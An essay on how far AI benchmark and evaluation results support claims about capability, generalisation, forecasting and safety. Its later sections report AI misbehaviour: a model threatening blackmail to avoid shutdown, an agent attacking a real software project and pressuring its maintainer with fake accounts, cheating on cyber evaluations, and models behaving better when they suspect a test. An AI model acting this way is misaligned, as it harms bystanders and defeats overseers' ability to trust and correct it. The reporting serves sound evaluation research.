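A test must also give consistent results. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that models had seemed to have. Inconsistency also limits how strongly a test's scores can correlate with an outcome. If the correlation between repeated scores is 0.40, the test's correlation with any perfectly measured outcome can be at most $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63. But consistency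 is not enough, since a model can make the same kind of mistake every time.

### Separating size from ability

Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so agreement between tests is less informative than it would be for people. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at $0.7 \times 0.7$, or 0.49.

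In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from ability using 4,395 open models and 19 multiple-choice tests from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The average correlation between two tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

Researchers often look for a few underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. Kearns adds size to this method. If model $j$ has $n_j$ weights, its ability $k$ and its rescaled score on test $i$ are

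$$c_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + u_{jk}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \ell_{ik}\,c_{jk} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $w_k$ is how strongly size affects the ability, $\ell_{ik}$ is how much the test depends on that ability, and $u_{jk}$ and $e_{ij}$ are residuals. The residual $e_{ij}$ includes quirks of a single test, such as confusing instructions.

With the usual method, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "artificial general ability", but Kearns thinks it mostly reflects model size. In the new analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

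This supports Kearns's interpretation less than it seems to. A version that rescaled the scores but left out model size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling probably broke up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the differences between models on that factor. Some of the rest may reflect how much data each model trained on, which the analysis did not include.

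Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a test not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tests, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the remaining test to work out how those scores related to the abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Prediction from | Average squared error on the top 20% |
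|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| An earlier method that also summarises other test scores | 1.473 |
| Kearns's method | 1.156 |

Kearns's method did better than the earlier one on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). About 70% of the average advantage came from a single test. Both methods were trying to predict the same scores, so it is fairer to compare their errors test by test. Doing so with the published figures gives $p \approx 0.18$, which is still inconclusive.

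The clearer result is that a model's scores on other tests predict its score on a new test much better than its size does. All 19 tests were multiple-choice and came from one collection, so this doesn't show that the estimated abilities would predict performance on open-ended work. When a paper reports that scores on its new maths benchmark agree with scores on an older one, a reader should check whether the agreement holds among models of similar size, and whether the new scores agree less with scores on tests of other subjects.

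### What benchmark makers report

Few papers go this far. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 articles for keywords, used a language model to narrow the results, and had 29 experts select and assess the final set.

| What the paper does | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
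|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Chooses at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, meaning the term, such as "harmlessness", had several possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

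These figures describe what authors reported, so they can't show how many benchmarks give misleading results. Authors can wrongly argue that their test is valid, or describe a good test poorly. Two reviewers assessed 46 of the papers independently and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. But the 16% for statistical testing is so low that these limitations are unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

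Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that, for instance by testing separately whether models can follow the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. The American maths contest AIME bans calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and results on it may not carry over to awkward ones.
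4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and keeping some items secret.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some unrelated reason.
8. Justify construct validity by explaining each step from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim.

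They apply this list to the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school maths. They are less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody had measured how much each skill contributes. Following the eighth recommendation would have exposed this gap, since it requires authors to justify using results on school problems as evidence of reasoning.

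### Lessons from babies and animals

Even when a result is well reported, researchers still have to think of rival explanations. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends six habits from psychologists who study babies and animals. Researchers should watch for their tendency to see human qualities in other beings, and should doubt their own hypotheses enough to run control experiments. They should vary the test items, look for the mechanism behind a result, and distinguish what a test-taker can do from how it performs on a particular test. They should also study errors and take negative results seriously.

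Mitchell's main example shows how long this can take. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. Almost all then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful individuals. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, babies chose each puppet about half the time.

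The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the second group's scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. The original team's controls did not cover the bouncing. A reader of an AI paper should likewise check which rival explanations the controls covered, and whether anyone outside the original team has repeated the result.

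Looking at a model's errors, not just its overall score, can reveal a rival explanation for its performance. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a more likely answer. This difference is an effect of its training to predict text, and the overall score alone would not have shown it.

### Standards for the two kinds of claim

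The table sets out what to look for in a paper or announcement.

| Claim | Standard | What a good report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Task population | The full range of tasks that the score represents, and how the evaluator sampled from it |
| Capability | Conditions | The model version, date, harness, budget and number of attempts |
| Capability | Elicitation | How hard the evaluator tried to get good performance, using separate practice items |
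| Capability | Uncertainty | An interval around the score, and around any lead over another model |
| Capability | Predictive value | Evidence that the scores predict results in the intended use |
| Generalisation | Training data | A search for similar material, or a good reason to think there was none |
| Generalisation | Difference | How the test cases differ from the training data, and by how much |
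| Generalisation | Rival explanations | Controls on which the rival explanations would predict a different result |
| Generalisation | Breadth | Results for several kinds of change and, for claims about models in general, several models |
| Generalisation | Cause | If the report names a mechanism or a source of the skill, an experiment that changes it |

An announcement that leaves out some information can usually still support a narrower claim. If it gives no evidence that a benchmark score has predictive value, the score still describes performance on that benchmark. If it gives no confidence interval, a reader can often calculate a rough one from the number of benchmark items. Missing information about the training data is harder to make up for.

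### A constructed example

This invented case shows how the standards work together. A developer writes 400 maths word problems after training a model. The model solves 328 of them, or 82%. The developer then retells each problem with a new story but the same calculation, and the model solves 296, or 74%. A search of the training data finds near-duplicates of 133 of the original problems, about a third.

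| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| 82% on the new problems | Under these conditions, the model solves about 78% to 86% of problems from this source. |
| 74% on the retold problems | The model solves about three-quarters of the retold problems, somewhat fewer than of the originals. |
| Near-duplicates of a third of the problems | At least a third of the problems resembled material in the training data. |

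The evidence supports more when we put it together. Even if the model solved every problem that had a near-duplicate, it must also have solved at least

$$\frac{328 - 133}{400 - 133} = \frac{195}{267} \approx 73\%$$

of the others. The strongest overall sentence is therefore that the model solves most problems of this kind, including at least 73% of the test problems with no known near-duplicate, and does somewhat worse when the story changes.

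The claim "It can reason" goes well beyond this, because the developer has tested only one kind of problem and one kind of change. Supporting it would require a definition of reasoning, results on other tests that should require reasoning, and evidence that the scores don't just reflect reading skill or practice with school maths. Tests with longer problems and unfamiliar combinations of steps would help. A claim about how the model solves the problems would usually also need evidence from its internals.

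The claim that the model only memorises is no better supported. The model solved at least 195 problems for which the search found no near-duplicate. Even if the search missed 30% of the problems that had near-duplicates, bringing their true number to 190, the model would still have solved at least 138 of the other 210, or 66%. Only retraining the model without the near-duplicates could show whether it needed them.

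Someone could defend the claim that a model is only memorising by counting any learned method as memorised, but by that definition a pupil who has learned long division is also only memorising.

The most useful missing evidence is a separate score for problems with near-duplicates and for the rest, which the developer could easily report because it already has the result for every problem. Suppose the model solved 90% of the problems with near-duplicates and 78% of the rest. Memory might explain the gap, but so might difficulty, because common types of problem are more likely both to have near-duplicates and to be easy. The retold problems can help separate these explanations. The model solved 32 fewer of them overall. If the whole loss came from the 133 problems with near-duplicates, its score on those would have fallen by 24 points and its score on the rest would not have changed, which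 would suggest that it had relied on familiar wording. If both scores fell by about 8 points, the new stories were probably just harder. Giving both versions to people would provide another check.

### Whether the standards should differ

Several researchers argue that one set of rules should govern the claims in both halves of the table of standards, even though the halves look different. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) proposes a single standard for measuring AI systems' capabilities, risks and effects. Its central requirement is that evaluators turn a vague idea into a precise concept before they choose a test. Lin argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence. Accuracy and consistency may be enough for a model that only sorts texts into categories, but a claim that a model simulates anxiety also needs evidence of construct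 validity and experimental controls.

Some claims about a model are easier to check than others, but this difference doesn't match the line between capability and generalisation. The case for separate standards is that capability claims can usually be checked. The school can see whether the product solves its pupils' problems, but nobody can look up whether a model has "really generalised". Some generalisation claims can be tested too. If the claim is that a model "adds numbers twice as long as any in its training data", an evaluator who knows the data can test it on a fair sample of such sums. "It has strong mathematical ability" sounds like a capability claim, but no single set of tasks defines it, so it needs the fuller argument that Cronbach and Meehl describe.

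Researchers also disagree about how much theory an evaluator needs. Freiesleben thinks that listing and checking the steps from score to conclusion can't give a word like "reasoning" its meaning. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, replies that evaluators can check whether a result carries over to a particular use without deciding what reasoning is. Each position seems right for a different kind of claim. An evaluator needs a theory of reasoning to report that a model has a reasoning ability, but not to predict its success on next term's homework.

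Reynolds also warns about combining studies. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most errors in AI-written drafts. It doesn't follow that lawyers who use this model will produce reliable work, because the second study may have used a different product, different tasks or more careful lawyers. Some companies advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools kept them free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

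The school could make a similar mistake by treating a high benchmark score or better homework marks as evidence that the homework helper improves its pupils' maths. The helper could achieve both by doing the work for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people's scores can rise when they use AI without any improvement in their own ability. To find out whether pupils had learned anything, the school would have to test them without the helper and compare them with pupils who had never used it.

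## When a decision depends on how a model generalises

Most people who read evaluations have a decision to make, such as whether to buy or release a model. If the decision concerns only tasks like those in the test, a success rate is enough, however the model achieves it. But some decisions also depend on what the model will do with untested tasks. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and so about how much it matters how a model succeeds.

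### The case that capability is enough

The school wants correct answers to homework problems, whether the model works them out or has practised thousands of similar problems. If a benchmark were a fair sample of the school's homework, the school would need only what Spiesberger and colleagues call a shallow gain, meaning one confined to that benchmark.

Developers can also keep adding tasks to the training data. Suppose the 1,000 most common kinds of office task make up 95% of all requests. A model trained well on each kind could handle nearly all requests, even if training on one kind never helped it with another. The developer could collect or generate more examples of tasks where users reported failures.

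Models also succeed on problems with unpublished answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and the ability to write and run code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of $2.33 each. The 95% interval for its accuracy is about 89% to just under 100%. A physicist with similar calculations to do has a strong reason to use the model, however it works internally.

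### What the physics results show

Some of the specialists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that solutions leaked into training data. Leakage is less likely to be the main explanation, though, because several of Astra's answers were first marked wrong for disagreeing with the specialists' solutions. The specialists then found errors in their own work, and Astra's answers were right. A model repeating a leaked solution would probably have repeated the error too.

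Memory still played a large part in the results. Without web access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 problems, even though many require formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that these models have memorised much of the physics literature. With web access, Astra had solved the same 46 problems and three more. If web access made no difference, three changed results would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the difference may be due to chance.

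To answer correctly, a model also had to adapt what it remembered or looked up. One problem concerns the Page time, a turning point in theories of how information leaves a black hole. A published paper does the calculation in five dimensions, but the problem asks for the result in four. Astra answered correctly, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

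The problems are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. The 98% is therefore evidence about adapting published calculations to new settings, and much weaker evidence about extending a theory. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, includes 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions of published work, on the grounds that research-level difficulty alone doesn't test the ability to extend a theory.

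A calculation also comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question and turned it into something a person or model can compute. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. The physicists have not measured this, and others in their field may have had different experiences.

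### What the solved open problems show

Models have solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. The blogger djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

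One large batch of results gives little support to the idea that the models are mostly finding counterexamples, which a fast enough search can sometimes turn up without much insight. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

Stored solutions can't explain these successes, because none existed. But a count of solved problems doesn't measure how far the solutions went beyond known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both relied on this trick and on two papers that had used it. This is a demanding kind of generalisation by recombination, because the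 model had to find places where the trick would work but nobody had tried it. Sauer remarks that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks too.

Such a count also gives no success rate, because it leaves out the problems that models tried and failed to solve. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October batch. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of all the problems the model was given. A mathematician who wants help with one particular open problem should start from a success rate like that 6%.

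The results refute the claim that models can only repeat what they have seen, but the mathematician can't tell from them whether her problem is among the 6%. To predict that, she would need some account of what makes a problem solvable by a model, and this need begins to weaken the argument for evaluating capability alone.

### Rare tasks and the lookup-table theory

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026), a short draft, proposes that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models have far more training data than people but generalise worse, so they should do badly at rare tasks. In the paper's example, a typical person would be only somewhat better at chess than at "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules, but a typical language model would be far better at chess.

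This leads to a prediction that someone could test. Tasks differ in how difficult they are and in how rarely people face them, and rarity should be a relatively better predictor of success for models than for people. Let $p$ be the chance of success on a task with difficulty $D$ and rarity $R$. An evaluator could fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,D - c\,R$$

once to people's results and once to a model's. The theory predicts that $c/b$, the cost of rarity relative to the cost of difficulty, will be larger for the model. For a person, changing the rules of chess might cost as much as facing a slightly stronger opponent. For the model, it might cost as much as facing a grandmaster instead of a beginner.

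The existing evidence is mixed. Older GPT models had trouble with Mitchell and Lewis's reordered alphabets, which hardly affected people. That fits the theory, but GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A defender of the theory could reply that Astra's developer may have trained it on similar games, which nobody outside the company can check.

As it stands, the theory can be made to fit any success, because "sufficiently similar" has no fixed meaning and a defender can always reply that the training data must have been similar enough. The theory also allows for success on rare tasks that split easily into common ones. Few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but both halves are ordinary. The physics calculations and Sauer's trick might also count as such tasks. To test the theory, someone would have to say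 in advance which tasks can be split, and measure rarity in the training data. A task's rarity in society is a poor substitute, because a developer could easily generate a million games of chmess for training.

Cunningham also suggests, in a passage marked for correction, that rarity explains why models fail at long tasks. A long task has more parts, so at least one of them is more likely to be rare. Suppose each of a job's 15 steps has a 5% chance of being too rare for the model. The model can then do $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, of such jobs. But a model that can do every step and makes random errors on 5% of them will also complete 46% of its attempts. The two models would have the same score and the same time horizon.

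An evaluator can tell whether rare steps or random slips cause the failures by giving the model each job ten times. If rare steps are the cause, 54% of the jobs will fail every time. If random slips are the cause, 99.8% of the jobs will succeed at least once. A user who can check the results should retry jobs that fail because of slips, but give jobs with a rare step to a person.

Critics of benchmarks similarly argued in 2025 that a problem requiring insight from a person may not require it from a model, so a high score on hard problems is weak evidence of wider competence. Much of their evidence came from models that failed when questions were reworded or included irrelevant facts, and the strongest models have since overcome many of these failures. The argument remains more convincing than that evidence, because the difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond had little relation to which questions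 models got wrong.

### Forecasts of future ability

A forecast concerns tasks that no current model can do, so current success rates cannot settle it. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from 2024, explains why people concerned about AI safety cared how well language models generalise. If the models could never reason carefully in new situations, AI dangerous enough to take over would require at least one more breakthrough. If they had no such fundamental limit, larger models might soon do the work of AI researchers.

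The post set out evidence against general reasoning in models. Models failed at rearranging coloured blocks, especially when unfamiliar words replaced the usual ones, and they did badly at scheduling and the ARC puzzles. Some of this evidence was poor. The reworded block puzzles had one object "feast" another, which might confuse people too, and a commenter found a scheduling problem that left out a travel time needed to solve it. The author gave a 75% chance that models would keep improving at blocks and ARC as they grew, and a 65% chance that the same architecture, with tools, would eventually do original AI research.

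Four months later, the author added that the results of OpenAI's o1-preview on the block puzzles, including the reworded ones, should make readers significantly more confident that language models can reason generally. Since then, GPT-6.2 has scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The pessimists were right about the models they tested, but those models' failures were poor evidence about later models, because developers changed the training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview in written reasoning, rather than just making GPT-4 larger.

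Forecasts from current ability have gone out of date even faster in mathematics. At the start of 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt considered a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve, according to Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that on 1 August OpenAI published ten results, each of which resolved or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem.

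Whether the trend continues depends partly on how models generalise, so a forecaster should do more than extend it. If models improve mainly because developers add more kinds of task to the training data, progress should slow where new examples are scarce or nobody can check the answers. If practice on some tasks increasingly helps with others, progress should spread to those areas as well. The scores so far fit either account. A forecaster would learn more from experiments, repeated for each new generation of models, that leave one kind of task out of training and measure how much practice on the rest improves performance on it.

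### Two safety decisions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, believes that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what the model can do.

Suppose a company needs to know whether its model can break into a business's network without human help. If the model does this once in a realistic simulation, the answer is yes. It doesn't matter whether the model invented the attack or memorised it, because a memorised attack also works. The evaluator must still confirm that the success was real, since AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The test must also require the model to perform the dangerous act itself, because a model could answer questions about it from memory.

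Failing a test is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable an agent appears. If the company also plans to publish the model's weights, it has to consider what others could train the model to do afterwards. AISI tested protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data, and found that this was effective but that further training could sometimes undo it.

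Readers can also mistake a single success for a forecast of behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could read a user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options one by one. Researchers who run such tests reply that the tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances. That is a fair defence, but it means the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

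Assurance that a model will behave well has to cover an open-ended range of situations, most of which have not arisen yet. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how hard that assurance is to get. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it attacked a real software project on the internet, though the attack did no harm. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test, into accepting it.

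In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The investigators stopped the transcript just before the attack and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about its situation.

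With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm someone and was outside the task. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replay, which did not use these additions, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

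An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have been reassured. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but say that checking this would take detailed information about the training. Five of the six other models in the replay also attacked often in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear for just three models, including Mythos 5.

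### Two readings of good behaviour

Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the replay, never attacked. It may have learned not to harm bystanders, or it may have held back because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. Its behaviour in the replay is consistent with both explanations, so Opus 5.5 might behave well in tests and worse elsewhere.

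Running a test more times may not reveal that a model would attack. Suppose a model attacks only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in 90% of runs and attacks in half of the rest, it will attack in 5% of all runs and has a 28% chance of completing 25 runs without attacking. If it suspects a test in every run, it will never attack, however many runs there are.

Newer models do not always behave better, even in tests. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The investigators left Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excusing its attacks in other simulations on the grounds that it knew nobody would get hurt, because some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. Mythos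 5 had given poor reasons for treating a real person as simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but human programmers often use such files too.

Suspicion of a test therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. To separate the two readings, evaluators can make simulations more realistic and report attack rates separately for runs with and without stated suspicion. But a model might suspect a test without writing it down. If researchers could find where a model represents that suspicion, they could suppress it and see whether the behaviour changed. The teams that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' auditing game had the weights and training data, and evaluators may need the same access here. The training data would also show whether the developer had trained the model on scenarios like the replay. If it had, a clean record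 on the replay would show only that the model had learned to handle that kind of scenario. Shallow generalisation is enough for the school's homework, but it can't support a promise about how a model will behave in situations no one has thought of.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | How often it does the buyer's own tasks | A success rate on a random sample of those tasks, with rare ones scored separately, repeated after each update |
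| Releasing a model that might have a dangerous ability | Whether a determined user could get it to do the harmful thing | One confirmed success for "yes"; for "no", failures across varied prompts, tools and large budgets, and after further training if the weights will be public |
| Assuring people that a model is safe | How it will behave in situations nobody has tested | Behaviour on long, realistic tasks, split by whether the model suspected a test; details of its safety training; work on its internals; monitoring in use |
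| Forecasting | What later models will do that present ones can't | Trends across several generations, and experiments on how far practice on some tasks helps with others |
| Scientific research | What a model has learned, and how | Models with open training data, controlled training, and interventions on internals |

A company deciding whether to release a model usually needs the evidence in both safety rows, because the model may have a dangerous ability that it isn't inclined to use, or may behave badly with ordinary abilities.

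The evidence needed for a decision often doesn't exist yet. The decision-maker can then choose a more limited option that the available evidence supports. For example, a company that can't show how an agent will behave on unfamiliar tasks could limit the agent to the kinds of tasks already tested, require a person to approve any irreversible action, and record the cases that fall outside the tests.
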